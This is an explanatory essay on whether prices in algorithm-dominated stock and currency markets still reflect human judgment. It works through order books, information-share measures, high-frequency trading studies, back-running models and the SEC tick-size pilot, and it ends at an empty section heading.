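# Whether markets dominated by machines still produce prices that people can interpret and steer

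## What would it mean for people to understand and steer a market price?

The price of a share is the amount at which a buyer and a seller last agreed to trade it. Many people who never trade depend on that price, including savers whose pensions hold the share, managers deciding whether their company can afford to raise money, and central bankers trying to gauge what investors expect. For most of the history of stock exchanges, people agreed to both sides of each trade. Software now places most orders in large financial markets, and much of it reacts to other software faster than anyone could read the orders.

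This alone does not settle whether prices still reflect human judgment. One fund's managers can spend a month deciding that a company is worth more than its price, then have a program buy the shares. At another fund, a program picks the company as well, and the trades look the same from outside.

### How a price forms

Most stock exchanges run a limit order book, a list of waiting orders to buy and sell that incoming orders trade against. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody meets that price. A market order trades immediately at the best available price. The bid-ask spread is the gap between the highest waiting bid to buy and the lowest waiting offer to sell.

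Suppose the best bid for a share is €40.00, and sellers have posted 800 shares at €40.02 and another 1,500 at €40.03. A market order to buy 2,000 shares takes all 800 at the lower price and 1,200 at the higher one. The best offer is now €40.03, and the midpoint between bid and offer has risen from €40.01 to €40.015. The exchange's computer produced that change by matching orders, which exchanges usually rank by price and then by time of arrival. The computer did not estimate what the company is worth, though the people or programs that placed the orders may have.

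Whoever posts a limit order takes a risk, because others may trade against it and will do so most eagerly when news has just made its price wrong. Linton and Mahmoodzadeh (2018), in *Implications of high-frequency trading for security markets*, treat the order as a free option that its sender gives to everyone else. For an order at the current price they approximate the option's value as

C / S ≈ σ√τ / √(2π)

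where C is the value of the option, S the share price, σ the share's volatility and τ the time for which the order stands unrevised. If a €40 share has a volatility of 30 percent a year, an order left alone for one second gives away a little under a fifth of a cent per share. An order that its sender can revise within a millisecond gives away about a thirtieth of that. The spread compensates for the risk, so a trader with faster machines can afford to quote a narrower one. The advantage reverses when the better-informed trader on the other side has the faster machine: the trader who posts the quotes then has to widen the spread for protection.

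Speed also matters less in some parts of the market than in others. An auction collects orders for a while and fills them at a single price, so a microsecond's lead matters less than it does in continuous trading. In a call for evidence on European equity trading, ESMA (2026), the European Union's securities regulator, found that continuous trading in visible order books declined between 2022 and 2025, as trading shifted to closing auctions, frequent batch auctions and dealers who trade with clients from their own holdings. According to industry data in The TRADE's *Europe increasingly becoming a patchwork of auctions and off-exchange trading, finds report*, the visible order book accounted for 27 percent of "addressable" trading in the last quarter of 2025, which is roughly the trading that other investors could in principle have joined.

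### From a pension fund to a matching engine

Suppose a pension fund's analysts study a manufacturer for three weeks and conclude that its shares, now at €40, are worth about €48. The investment committee agrees to buy 500,000 of them. Orders of this size are routine. In an interview for HEC Paris' *Algorithmic Trading Is Reshaping Financial Markets*, finance professor Thierry Foucault describes asset managers who trade millions of shares of one company in a day as money flows into and out of their funds.

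A market order for half a million shares would fill at higher and higher prices as it used up the lowest offers, so the fund's trader uses an execution algorithm, software that cuts a large order into small ones and sets the timing, price and size of each. One common design spreads the purchases evenly over time. Another buys in proportion to the market's trading volume, and an "iceberg" order displays only a small part of the quantity wanted. The trader makes the last human decisions in the purchase when she picks the volume-based program and sets a two-day period and a maximum price of €40.60.

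At 10:14 the next morning the program has fallen slightly behind its schedule and sends an order for 200 shares. The broker's system checks the price and size against preset limits, a type of check that the law firm CMS lists as mandatory in its *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. A router selects an exchange, and the exchange's matching engine, the computer that keeps the order book, pairs the order with a waiting offer. Linton and Mahmoodzadeh report that the London Stock Exchange's engine had a delay of 600,000 microseconds before 2000 and 113 microseconds by February 2011. Light needs about 37,200 microseconds to travel from London to New York and back, so distance now adds more delay than computing, and some firms pay to keep their servers in the exchange's own building.

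The seller of the 200 shares may well be a market maker, a firm that continuously quotes prices to both buyers and sellers and tries to earn the spread between them. Its software can set prices without assessing the manufacturer. After the sale, it may raise its quotes for this share and for others that tend to move with it. Many market makers engage in high-frequency trading (HFT), which is algorithmic trading that depends on reacting within milliseconds or microseconds and involves holding positions only briefly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2010 description, which Linton and Mahmoodzadeh reproduce, adds that such firms trade with their own money, cancel many orders soon after sending them and try to end the day holding almost nothing.

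Other HFT programs may join in. An arbitrage program compares the share's price with that of an index fund that contains it and trades when the two diverge. A directional program predicts from the run of small purchases that more will follow, and buys ahead of them. If the company had published news that morning, a third program would have scanned the text for its name and traded on the keywords. A systematic fund trades over longer periods, often days or months, and buys or sells whatever a fixed rule selects from data such as past returns or reported profits. If the rule classifies the manufacturer's shares as expensive, the systematic fund may sell them to the pension fund. People wrote that rule, but nobody at the systematic fund has formed a view of this company.

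By the second afternoon the fund owns its shares and the price is €40.40. After about 2,500 small trades, the price reflects the committee's opinion, though none of the programs on the other side had access to the analysts' reasons.

### What the share of algorithmic trading measures

Official statistics would count all of those purchases as algorithmic trading, in which software decides the timing, price or size of orders, and sometimes what to trade. Patnaik, Singhvi and colleagues (2026) report in *Market Pulse*, the monthly review of the National Stock Exchange of India, that such trading made up 57 percent of the exchange's share turnover by value between April and June 2026, up from 39 percent in the financial year 2014–15. It made up 66 percent in equity derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on shares or share indices. For Europe, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic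 Trading in the EU* (2026) describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception nowadays, though it gives no percentage.

In India, the share of turnover that came from mobile phones also rose over the same eleven years, from 1.1 to 22.7 percent, while the share from brokers' dealing terminals fell from 62.8 to 21.1 percent. Professional dealers lost business both to servers in the exchange's data centre and to people trading on their phones. Private individuals still accounted for a third of turnover in shares in the spring of 2026.

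These percentages measure volume, and ESMA's definition makes them a poor measure of human judgment. ESMA counts an order as algorithmic if a computer set any of its terms, even if a trader had to approve it before it went out. It doesn't count an order that a trader types in by hand after software has recommended the trade. The statistics therefore treat the pension fund's order as machine trading despite the three weeks of analysis behind it, and treat a person who manually enters every trade a program suggests as a human trader.

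Estimates of HFT's share vary even more. For 100 stocks in nine EU countries in May 2013, ESMA put it at 24 to 43 percent of the value traded, depending on the method, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2014). The share also depends on the unit. WatersTechnology's *Esma Examines HFT, CSDs in Risk Report* says ESMA found that HFT made up about 60 percent of orders but only 22 percent of value, as one would expect from firms that cancel many of their orders. Both sets of figures are over ten years old. A better guide to influence is whose orders move prices permanently, but measuring that takes different data and methods.

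### What a price can carry

Hayek made the classic argument that prices work without anyone understanding them in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), before electronic trading existed. He saw the central difficulty of an economy as the scattering of the knowledge it needs among people who each know a little about particular places and moments, such as where a ship is sailing half empty, a warehouse has a surplus or a machine is standing idle. A planner could not gather all this in time, and Hayek thought that much of it could not be recorded in statistics at all.

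Hayek's example is tin. When a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises. Manufacturers use less tin and look for substitutes, and makers of the substitutes adjust in turn. Almost none of them know what caused the rise, and they do not even need to know whether supply fell or demand rose. Hayek compared them to an engineer who watches a few dials.

The argument carries over to shares only in part. A manufacturer who knows what a tonne of tin is worth to his own factory needs only the price to decide whether to buy it. Someone who buys a share is paying for its fundamental value, which is the income it will produce for its owner, discounted for time and risk. That income is much the same for every holder. When the price jumps, the buyer has to guess whether others have learned something about the company. If the price already reflected everything they had learned,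 he would not need to do any research.

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), the economists Grossman and Stiglitz described this difficulty as a paradox. If prices revealed everything that informed traders knew, nobody could earn back the cost of becoming informed. Everyone would stop paying for research, and prices would then reveal nothing. But then a single trader could profit by doing research, so this state could not last either.

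Their model shows what breaks the circle. A share pays θ + ε. Any trader can learn θ in advance by paying a cost c, while nobody can learn ε. Traders who have paid buy more when θ is high and so push the price up. Traders who have not paid see only the price and try to work back to θ. They cannot do so exactly, because the number of shares on sale also varies at random, and a high price may reflect good news or merely a scarcity of sellers. This random variation is the model's noise, price movement unrelated to information about fundamental value. As more traders pay for research, the price reveals more of θ and the advantage of having paid shrinks. The two groups end up equally well off when

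1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between the price and θ, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε, so a high n means research can uncover much of what there is to know. The formula holds as long as some traders pay for research and others do not. Whenever research costs anything, the right-hand side is greater than zero, so the price never fully reveals θ. The gap is just large enough to compensate the traders who pay for research.

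The formula does not include the amount of noise. Within the same range, extra noise makes research more profitable, so more traders pay for it, and the price becomes exactly as informative as it was before. If trading programs only added random movement, this model would not predict less informative prices. Grossman and Stiglitz proved this for the special case in which traders have identical attitudes to risk and the variables are normally distributed, and said that they had no general proof. The model also assumes that uninformed traders learn only from the price. A program that detects an analyst's purchase while it is under way, as the directional program did above, could take some of the profit from the research before the analyst's fund does.

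### Prediction, explanation and control

Hayek's tin users and the pension fund's committee want different things from a price, so we have to judge machine-dominated markets separately against each need.

A prediction test measures price informativeness, which is how well today's prices predict later fundamentals, such as company earnings. A researcher can compare many companies' share prices at the end of one year with their profits over the next few years, and see how much of the difference in profits between companies the prices predicted. The result doesn't depend on whether people or programs did the trading.

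Under an explanation test, prices are interpretable if people can relate their level and changes to information about fundamental value. Knowing the mechanics is not enough, because in the order-book example anyone can identify the order that moved the midpoint by half a cent without knowing whether its sender had information about the company. Stories told afterwards are also weak evidence, since a commentator can find some cause for almost any fall. A good explanation should also fit the days when similar news came out and the price did not move.

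A control test checks whether people can steer the market, that is, deliberately change how prices form or what follows from them. They have done so by blunt means. In the late 1960s, when paperwork overwhelmed brokers, the New York Stock Exchange closed on Wednesdays so that staff could catch up. Later the United States cut the smallest price step for most shares from an eighth of a dollar to one cent, which allowed far narrower spreads. People can also leave the price alone and change its consequences, for example by letting pension funds value their holdings at an average over several years. ESMA notes that European Union law requires trading algorithms to be testable and controllable, and ESMA's own non-binding guidance adds that a firm should be able to suspend an outside supplier's program without the supplier's consent. Such rules help each firm control its own software, but they do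 not guarantee that anyone can control the combined effect of all the programs.

A market can pass one of these tests and fail another. The price of tin is a good guide for tin users, though few of them could explain it. When a harvest fails, the price of wheat is easy to explain, but people can't lower it at will. A price fixed by government decree is easy to explain and control, but it conveys little information. Hayek noted that the price system communicates less well as prices become more rigid.

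The answer depends as much on the length of time as on the test. Linton and Mahmoodzadeh note that on 15 October 2014 the market for US government bonds had one of its busiest days ever, with most of the movement in half an hour and no apparent economic cause. Prices in that half-hour fail the explanation test, even if bond prices over the whole year pass it. The prediction test hardly applies within a millisecond, since a company's prospects seldom change that fast and its accounts appear a few times a year at most. Nobody can intervene that fast either, though people can set limits beforehand and rewrite the market's rules afterwards. A price that is wrong for a second may do no harm if it is corrected before anyone acts on it, but a saver whose standing order to sell went through during that second has permanently lost money.

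## Whose orders move prices, people's or machines'?

Many orders leave no lasting mark on the price. The pension fund's program may buy the last 200 shares on offer at €40.02, which lifts the midpoint by half a cent. If a market maker posts a new offer at €40.02 a second later, the midpoint drops back. But if traders learn that the manufacturer has won a large contract, they raise their quotes and keep them there. Economists therefore split each price change into a part that lasts and a part that fades to find out whose orders matter.

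### Lasting and temporary price changes

The usual model describes the price at time t as

pₜ = mₜ + sₜ, where mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + wₜ

Here p is the midpoint, m its permanent part and s its temporary part. Each w shifts m permanently, and nothing in the past helps predict the next w. The temporary part drifts back towards zero. Researchers can't observe m or s directly, so they estimate them from the whole run of prices, including later ones. If a share jumps from €40.00 to €40.05 and then settles at €40.02, about two cents of the jump were permanent and three were temporary.

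Economists usually interpret the permanent part as information about value and the temporary part as noise. That interpretation is generous, because the model can't distinguish good news from mistaken buying that keeps a price too high all day. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2013), in *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, fitted the model separately to each stock on each day, so "permanent" in their results can't mean much more than lasting for the rest of the day.

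### Hasbrouck's information share

Joel Hasbrouck's *One Security, Many Markets* (1995) introduced the most common way to divide up the permanent part. Suppose exchanges A and B both trade the manufacturer's shares. The two prices can differ for a moment but can't drift apart, because arbitrage traders buy on the cheaper exchange and sell on the dearer one. Suppose also that in each second A's price moves to close 20 percent of the gap and B's price moves to close 30 percent:

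change in A = −0.2 × (A − B) + e₁

change in B = 0.3 × (A − B) + e₂

The gap is the one left over from the second before. The terms e₁ and e₂ are the innovations, the parts of each change that past prices did not predict. (Researchers working with real data also include many earlier price changes on the right-hand side.)

If A's price jumps by one cent without warning, half of the remaining gap closes in each following second, and both prices end up 0.6 cents higher than they started. A surprise jump of one cent on B eventually raises both by 0.4 cents. The permanent change is therefore

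w = 0.6e₁ + 0.4e₂

A's information share is the fraction of the variance of w that comes from A's innovations. If A's and B's innovations are uncorrelated and each have a variance of one, A contributes 0.6² = 0.36 and B contributes 0.4² = 0.16, so A's share is 0.36 / 0.52, or 69 percent.

The innovations are usually correlated, because the same news reaches both exchanges within the same second. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance of w rises to 0.36 + 0.16 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.76, and the extra 0.24 comes from both exchanges jointly. Hasbrouck's method puts one series first and attributes to it everything the two have in common. If A comes first, e₂ is written as 0.5e₁ plus an unrelated remainder with a variance of 0.75. Then w equals 0.8e₁ plus 0.4 times that remainder, and A's share is 0.64 / 0.76, or 84 percent. If B comes first, A is credited only with the variance that B's innovations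 can't explain, which is 0.6² × 0.75 = 0.27, and its share drops to 36 percent.

The data do not show which order is right. Many researchers report the average, here 60 percent, by convention. In *Price discovery measures and High-frequency Data*, which covers Dow Jones stocks on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq from March to May 2011, some ranges between the two answers were too wide to use. Finer time steps help, because a one-second step lumps together a move on one exchange and the other's response a few milliseconds later. But they also change the answer, and Fruet Dias, Fernandes and Scherrer showed that information shares calculated over different time steps are not comparable.

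The main alternative is the component share, which builds on work by Gonzalo and Granger (1995). It uses only the weights in w, so A's component share is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 60 percent, whatever the correlation. Fruet Dias and colleagues found that it does not depend on the time step either. But as *Measures of Contributions to Price Discovery* points out, only the information share accounts for how much each market's innovations vary. If the variance of B's innovations rose from one to four in the uncorrelated example, A's information share would fall from 69 to 36 percent, while its component share would stay at 60 percent.

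### Low noise can pass for speed

Most researchers who use these measures want to know which price reflects news first. Putniņš, in *What do price discovery metrics really measure?*, tested whether the measures can identify that price. He simulated a share whose true value moved randomly and two prices that followed it, each with its own delay and amount of noise. One price always lagged the true value by five seconds and had noise of five basis points (0.05%). For the other, he simulated 121 combinations of delay and noise a thousand times each.

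In one combination, the second price was the slower of the two, with a delay of seven seconds, but it had only one basis point of noise. Its information share averaged 70 percent and its component share 85 percent, so it appeared to lead by either measure. When Putniņš raised its noise to five basis points and kept the delay the same, the shares fell to 27 and 37 percent. Across the whole grid, the component share gave the wrong leader in 43 combinations and the information share in 24.

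Part of the problem is that people mean different things by price discovery, which still has no universally accepted definition, according to *Misguided Price Discovery*. People have good reason to value low noise if they want the most reliable price at any moment, but not if they want to know where news enters the market.

Putniņš's remedy combines the two measures in a ratio that Yan and Zivot derived in 2010. For the second price it is

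(IS₂ / IS₁) × (CS₁ / CS₂)

where IS is the information share and CS the component share. A value above one means that the second price leads. Inserting the averages for the slow, quiet price gives (0.70 / 0.30) × (0.15 / 0.85), or about 0.41, which correctly puts it behind. A rescaled version of the ratio found the faster price in every combination where the delays differed. It works only for two prices at a time, though, and noise affected it somewhat when Putniņš changed the way the simulated markets adjusted.

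The correction can reverse published findings. A 2012 study of the European Union's emission permits concluded that futures, contracts to buy or sell at a later date, led the market for immediate delivery and that their lead was growing. With the corrected measure, Putniņš found that the market for immediate delivery led and the futures' contribution was shrinking. Fernandes and Scherrer (2022) also found that which market appears to lead depends heavily on whether researchers correct for noise.

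Fast market makers revise their quotes constantly and often keep spreads narrow, which makes their prices less noisy. That could give them a high information share even if they learn nothing before anyone else, which matters when we compare machines with people.

### What high-frequency firms' trades did to prices

People and machines trade on the same exchanges, so comparing them requires data that identify who sent each order. Brogaard and colleagues obtained such data from Nasdaq for 120 American stocks in 2008 and 2009, and dropped two because of missing prices. Nasdaq had classified 26 firms as high-frequency traders, based on what it knew about its customers and how they traded, such as how often a firm switched between owning shares and owing them within a day. These firms accounted for about 42 percent of trading volume in the largest stocks and 18 percent in the smallest.

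For every second, the researchers measured how much each group had bought and sold with market orders and subtracted the amount predicted from the previous ten seconds. They then estimated how much the permanent part of the price moved with the unexpected remainder. In large stocks, $10,000 of unexpected buying by HFT firms was associated with a permanent price rise of 0.55 basis points, compared with 0.34 for the same amount of buying by everyone else, so the HFT firms' market orders carried more information per dollar. On the tenth of days with the largest permanent price movements, the figures were 1.37 and 0.89.

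But everyone else also traded in larger amounts. Dividing the variance that Brogaard and colleagues attribute to each group by the total variance of permanent price changes gives something close to an information share:

| Stocks | HFT firms' market orders | Other traders' market orders | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 11% | 11% | 78% |
| Medium | 11% | 13% | 77% |
| Small | 8% | 16% | 76% |

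The split is approximate because the remainder includes any overlap between the two groups' orders. Still, the HFT firms' market orders contributed no more than other traders' in large stocks, and about half as much in small stocks. The direction of other traders' market orders also predicted price changes for longer, eight to nine seconds compared with three to four for the HFT firms' orders.

The firms' limit orders had the opposite relation to prices. When somebody traded against an HFT firm's quote, the permanent price tended to move against the firm, as it does for market makers who deal with better-informed customers. Counting both kinds of order, HFT firms traded in the direction of permanent price changes and against temporary ones. Since every purchase is somebody else's sale, all other traders together must have done the reverse, but that doesn't mean they knew nothing.

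The 26 very fast proprietary firms don't include large banks with their own fast trading desks. "Other traders" covers those desks, the pension funds that buy through execution algorithms, and people typing in their own orders, so the study can't isolate what people contributed.

### Prices that move without a trade

The large remainder in the table makes sense if traders often change their quotes before anyone trades. A later study, *Price Discovery without Trading* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2019), used regulatory data to classify limit orders as well as trades. A market order moved the price more than a limit order did, but limit orders were so much more numerous that they accounted for most price discovery. HFT firms sent most of the limit orders, and their limit orders provided most of the price discovery. According to *Intraday return predictability, informed limit orders and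 algorithmic trading*, a 2015 draft of the study covered 15 Canadian stocks, so these data are more than ten years old too.

This is the strongest evidence of machine influence, and it means that looking only at trades understates HFT firms' importance. But their contribution varied. When prices became volatile, traders submitted fewer limit orders and these orders contributed less to price discovery, which the study attributes to changes in HFT firms' behaviour. In the earlier Nasdaq data, the firms' share of trading rose slightly on volatile days. Both results may be right, since the Nasdaq result covers only orders that led to a trade, while the other covers all orders.

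### Three currencies and one futures contract

People's orders are easier to tell apart from computers' in currency trading. In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine, Hjalmarsson and Vega studied trading among the dollar, euro and yen between 2003 and 2007 on an electronic platform that recorded whether a person or a computer entered each order. One strategy they examined was triangular arbitrage, which Linton and Mahmoodzadeh describe as buying yen with dollars, selling the yen for euros and selling the euros for dollars.

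Suppose a euro costs $1.10 and a dollar costs ¥150. A euro should then cost ¥165. If somebody offers euros at ¥164.80, a program can turn a million dollars into 150 million yen, then into about €910,200, and finally into about $1,001,200. Its purchases push the price of the euro up towards ¥165. Chaboud and co-authors found that such opportunities became rarer as algorithmic trading grew, mainly because computers traded against quotes that were out of line. This is good evidence that machines made the three prices more consistent with one another. However, a program can make these trades without any information about the Japanese economy, and it would find nothing to trade if the three prices were consistent but wrong.

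A more recent paper, *Nanosecond Microstructure*, by Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp, studied futures on the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large euro-area companies, from January to August 2025. The exchange's data did not name traders, so the researchers sorted orders by how soon they followed the latest trade. Only specialised chips that apply very simple rules can respond within one microsecond, so the researchers called those orders "ultra-fast". They classed responses between one and ten microseconds as high-frequency trading and put everything slower in a third group. Ultra-fast orders were roughly six times as common as high-frequency ones.

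Taibi and colleagues judged whether an order was informative by comparing estimates of the fair price at the original trade, at the response and 15 seconds after the response. If the estimate rises from 5,400.0 to 5,400.2 and then to 5,400.6, the first rise of 0.2 counts as signal because the price kept moving in the same direction. If the estimate instead falls to 5,399.8 after the first rise, the 0.2 counts as noise. The high-frequency group had the highest typical ratio of signal to noise. The ultra-fast group's ratio was lower and close to the slow group's, so beyond some point extra speed did not come with better predictions.

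The ratio is a flawed way to compare groups because it includes price changes that other traders caused between the original trade and the response. That interval is a fraction of a microsecond for the ultra-fast group but often more than a tenth of a second for the slow one. A price that proves accurate after 15 seconds may also prove wrong after 15 minutes. The slow group again combines people with ordinary algorithms. The study is a working paper on a single, very heavily traded product, and one of the researchers works for the exchange's owner. It extends the evidence on who leads over a few seconds to 2025, but its ratio is not an information share, so it can't update the older estimates of how much of the permanent price change each group accounts for.

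### Being first and finding out

Linton and Mahmoodzadeh retell the legend that Nathan Rothschild learned of the victory at Waterloo a day before other investors in London and made a fortune buying bonds. If the story is true, then measured by information share, his trades would account for most of the rise in bond prices. But he had not produced the information, and without his trades the price would have risen a day later.

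Much of what fast programs trade on is information that people produce. Brogaard and colleagues examined 209 releases of American economic statistics, such as consumer confidence and home sales, in 2008 and 2009. HFT firms used market orders to buy after better-than-expected figures and sell after worse-than-expected ones, and the price then drifted the same way for several more seconds. These orders moved prices towards where they were going anyway. Government statisticians and survey organisations had produced the figures, and human forecasters had set the expectations. But other traders bought and sold even larger amounts at the HFT firms' waiting quotes, so overall the firms sold after good news and bought after bad.

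HFT firms also get information from other prices. When American shares rose as a whole, the firms bought individual stocks, probably because index futures had moved first. Linton and Mahmoodzadeh give the example of a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that both track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If a fund manager in Chicago buys the futures because she expects higher profits, a program's trades may spread her opinion to the price of the New York fund and then to the share prices of hundreds of companies she has never looked at.

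Programs also react to orders. The HFT firms in the Nasdaq data tended to buy when the order book showed bids for more shares than were for sale. Using similar data, Nicholas Hirschey found that HFT firms' market orders in one second predicted other traders' market orders afterwards. If a directional program buys ahead of the pension fund in this way, a researcher will credit the HFT firm with part of a price rise that began with the work of the fund's analysts.

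Brogaard and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because they removed the part of HFT orders that earlier trading predicted. But their correction uses only the previous ten seconds of trading, and the pension fund's order ran for two days. A program that detected a slower pattern would still appear to have information of its own.

Fast traders do discover some information. By combining thousands of quotes from many markets, they can detect a shortage of sellers that no single participant has noticed, and Brogaard and colleagues point out that it is unclear how such information would get into prices without HFT firms. But this information is mostly about trading over the next few seconds and seldom about what a company will earn. A separate question is whether fast traders' quick reactions also take away analysts' profit, which would affect whether anyone keeps producing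 the slower information about companies.

### Does a high machine share mean less human judgment?

An information share, like a share of orders, describes only the last step before a price changes, and human judgment may have entered at any earlier step. If machines send 90 percent of the orders in a market and have an information share of 70 percent, human judgment could still account for more than 30 percent of price changes. One program might read a profit warning and trade on it, and a second might copy the move to a competitor's shares. Both count as machine trading, though both prices depend on what a finance director wrote.

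In the Nasdaq data for 2008 and 2009, slower traders' orders had at least as large a part in permanent price changes as the HFT firms' market orders did. We would not expect this if machines had displaced human judgment. In the 2025 futures data, ultra-fast activity rose and fell with that of the slow group, which Taibi and colleagues take as a sign that the fastest programs mainly respond to slower traders' orders. Busy news days could also have brought both groups into the market at once.

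None of this proves that people made those decisions. The slower traders include systematic funds that pick stocks by a fixed rule as well as funds whose analysts visit factories. If systematic funds gradually replaced the analysts, the information shares of fast and slow traders could stay the same while much less human judgment went into prices. HFT firms' share could also rise without any decline in human judgment, if they became better at passing on what analysts found.

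To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to trace each small order back to the large order it came from, and the large order back to whoever or whatever chose the share. Brokers and fund managers hold parts of that record, including the instructions given to execution algorithms. The Nasdaq and Euro Stoxx studies had only the exchange's records. The currency data separated orders entered at a keyboard from those sent by a computer, but could not show whether a person had decided on a trade before handing it to a program.

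## Do fast algorithms leave anyone a reason to research companies?

By Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning, a fund will pay for research only if it can earn back the cost by trading. Fast programs can reduce that profit without using any research on the company, because they can trade on information in the fund's own orders.

### How programs detect a large buyer

The pension fund's small trades hid the size of its order at any one moment, but they also gave other traders two days to notice a pattern, such as purchases of similar size at regular intervals. If a program detects the buyer and buys the same shares, it raises the price of those the fund still needs. It later sells its shares at a profit, sometimes to the fund itself.

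*Back-Running* (Yang and Zhu, 2020) gives the practice this name because the program reacts to orders that the exchange has already filled. A front-runner, by contrast, is a broker who knows of a client's order and trades ahead of it, breaking a duty to the client. A back-runner has no such duty, and most people accept, some reluctantly, that back-running is legal.

Yang and Zhu cite two studies that observed such behaviour directly. In Swedish shares, van Kervel and Menkveld (2019) found that some HFT firms at first took the other side of institutions' large orders, but switched to trading in the same direction as the institution if an order went on for a long time. Korajczyk and Murphy (2019) found a similar pattern in Canada. After a rule change there made electronic messages to exchanges more expensive, HFT declined and institutions' trading costs fell.

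### A research budget that stops paying

Yang and Zhu's model divides a trading day into two halves. With one informed investor, the morning works like this:

x₁ = β(v − p₀) + z

p₁ = p₀ + λ(x₁ + u₁)

s = x₁ + ε

Here v is the share's true value, which only the investor knows, and p₀ is the opening price. The investor orders x₁ shares, and people who know nothing about v order u₁. A market maker sees only the total and sets p₁, its best estimate of v. After the morning's trades, the back-runner observes s, the investor's order plus an error ε. In the afternoon the investor and the back-runner both trade, and the market maker sets a new price in the same way.

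The investor adds the random quantity z to her order to hide what she knows from the back-runner. Without z, a back-runner who saw the order exactly could divide it by β and know as much as she does. But z also makes her trade more or less than she would otherwise choose. In practice, a fund can randomise by varying the size and timing of its trades. Yang and Zhu cite a 2018 study by Sağlam, who found that clients' orders cost more to execute when brokers split them in a regular pattern.

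Suppose a fund can spend €75,000 to learn exactly what the manufacturer is worth. The shares open at €40, and their true value has a standard deviation of €2 around that price. Uninformed traders' net orders have a standard deviation of 50,000 shares in each half of the day, and back-runners see the fund's morning order without error. The research cost is an addition to Yang and Zhu's model, in which the investor gets her information for free. Their formulas give the following results.

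| | No back-runner | One back-runner | Ten back-runners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund's expected trading profit | €87,800 | €64,700 | €68,100 |
| Profit after research costs | €12,800 | −€10,300 | −€6,900 |
| Uncertainty about value resolved by midday | 31% | 23% | 25% |
| Uncertainty about value resolved by the close | 65% | 73% | 75% |

(The last two rows show the percentage fall in the variance of the share's value, given the prices so far.)

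One back-runner makes the research unprofitable. The fund's trading profit drops by €23,100. The back-runner gets €18,500 of that, and the rest reduces uninformed traders' losses. If the share is really worth €42, the fund buys about 33,000 shares in the morning when there is no back-runner. When there is one, the fund aims for about 28,000 and adds or subtracts a random number with a standard deviation of 8,000. Extra back-runners compete with one another, which helps the fund a little, but even with an unlimited number its trading profit would be only about €70,700.

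A study that cost €50,000 would still be profitable in every column, so back-running eliminates the research that was barely worth doing. In the model, the fund's profit is proportional to the amount of uninformed trading. A small company with few traders may take as long to study as a large one, so we expect research on small companies to disappear first.

If the fund does the research, the back-runner makes the price less informative at midday and more informative at the close, because the fund holds back in the morning but two traders act on what it knows in the afternoon. *Back-Running* (Yang and Zhu, 2016), a draft that models a single back-runner, concludes that back-running delays price discovery. The published version allows for several back-runners and finds that they can either delay price discovery or speed it up. But if the fund cancels the study, nobody has any information to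 trade on, and the day's trading resolves none of the uncertainty.

Unequal access to market data can have a similar effect. *Differential Access to Price Information in Financial Markets* (Easley, O'Hara and Yang, 2016) models exchanges that sell price data to only some traders. In the model, this discourages research into fundamental value, compared with a market in which all traders see the prices.

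### The month before an earnings announcement

Researchers can't observe studies that funds never commissioned, but they can check how much of a company's news gets into the price before the company publishes it. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, introduced the price jump ratio for this purpose. In the version that Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, calculate, it is

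price jump ratio = abnormal return from day −1 to day +1 / abnormal return from day −21 to day +1

Day 0 is the day of the earnings announcement, and the count includes only trading days. The abnormal return is the part of a share's return that the overall market's movement does not explain.

Suppose a share has an abnormal return of 10 percent over the whole period. If 4 points of it come in the three days around the announcement, the ratio is 0.4, and traders had anticipated more than half of the news. With 7 points, the ratio is 0.7 and they had anticipated much less. The ratio means little when the total return is close to zero. It can also rise because a company puts more information into its announcement, even if analysts work as hard as before.

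Weller used 54,879 observations, each covering one American stock in one quarter, with market data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He estimated algorithmic trading from measures such as the number of cancelled orders per trade and the proportion of trades for fewer than 100 shares. He uses the term more narrowly than usual, to mean only high-speed computer-assisted trading. Some of the small trades may still come from a fund's own execution algorithm.

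Comparing companies with one another would be misleading, because programs trade some kinds of stock much more than others. Weller instead gave each stock and each month its own baseline, a method Ibikunle and colleagues adopted. This tests whether prices anticipated less of a company's news in quarters when programs traded its shares unusually heavily, after allowing for anything that affected all stocks that month. For each standard deviation of extra algorithmic trading, Weller found that prices contained 9 to 13 percent less information, and the loss began up to a month before the announcement. His data are at least nine years old, since the journal accepted the paper in October 2017.

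Such baselines can't rule out a cause that changes from quarter to quarter within one company. A takeover rumour, for instance, might attract fast programs and also make the next earnings harder to predict.

### What a five-cent price step did

The SEC ran a two-year experiment that avoids much of this problem. In 2016 it raised the tick size, the smallest step by which a price can change, from one cent to five for 1,200 randomly chosen small companies. A comparison group kept the one-cent tick.

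A larger tick makes quick trades less profitable. If the spread is one tick wide, a program that buys at the offer and sells at the bid gives up one tick per share. A back-runner who expects the price to rise by three cents can therefore make money with a one-cent tick but not with a five-cent one. Charles Lee and Edward Watts, two accounting researchers, used the pilot to find out what happens to research when fast trading declines. In an early draft of their study, *Tick Size Tolls* (2018), they also predicted that speed would be worth less and that fewer programs would trade against outdated quotes.

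Andrews (2021) reports in *The Fast and the Incurious* that algorithmic trading fell by almost 11 percent more in the stocks with the larger tick than in the comparison group. More people searched the SEC's website for those companies' filings, especially in the weeks before earnings announcements. Share returns over the 60 days before an announcement also predicted more of the earnings news. Lee's explanation is that automated traders had been driving out traders who depend on fundamental research, and that these traders returned when fast trading declined.

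This is better evidence of cause and effect than Weller's, because the companies in the two groups differed only by chance before the pilot. However, the SEC changed the tick and not the amount of algorithmic trading, so the tick could have affected research in other ways. For example, a larger tick keeps spreads wider, which makes it more expensive to trade on what an analyst finds and probably discouraged research, yet interest in the filings still increased. The pilot covered only small companies, and Lee warns that large ones may respond differently.

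### Programs that supply liquidity and programs that take it

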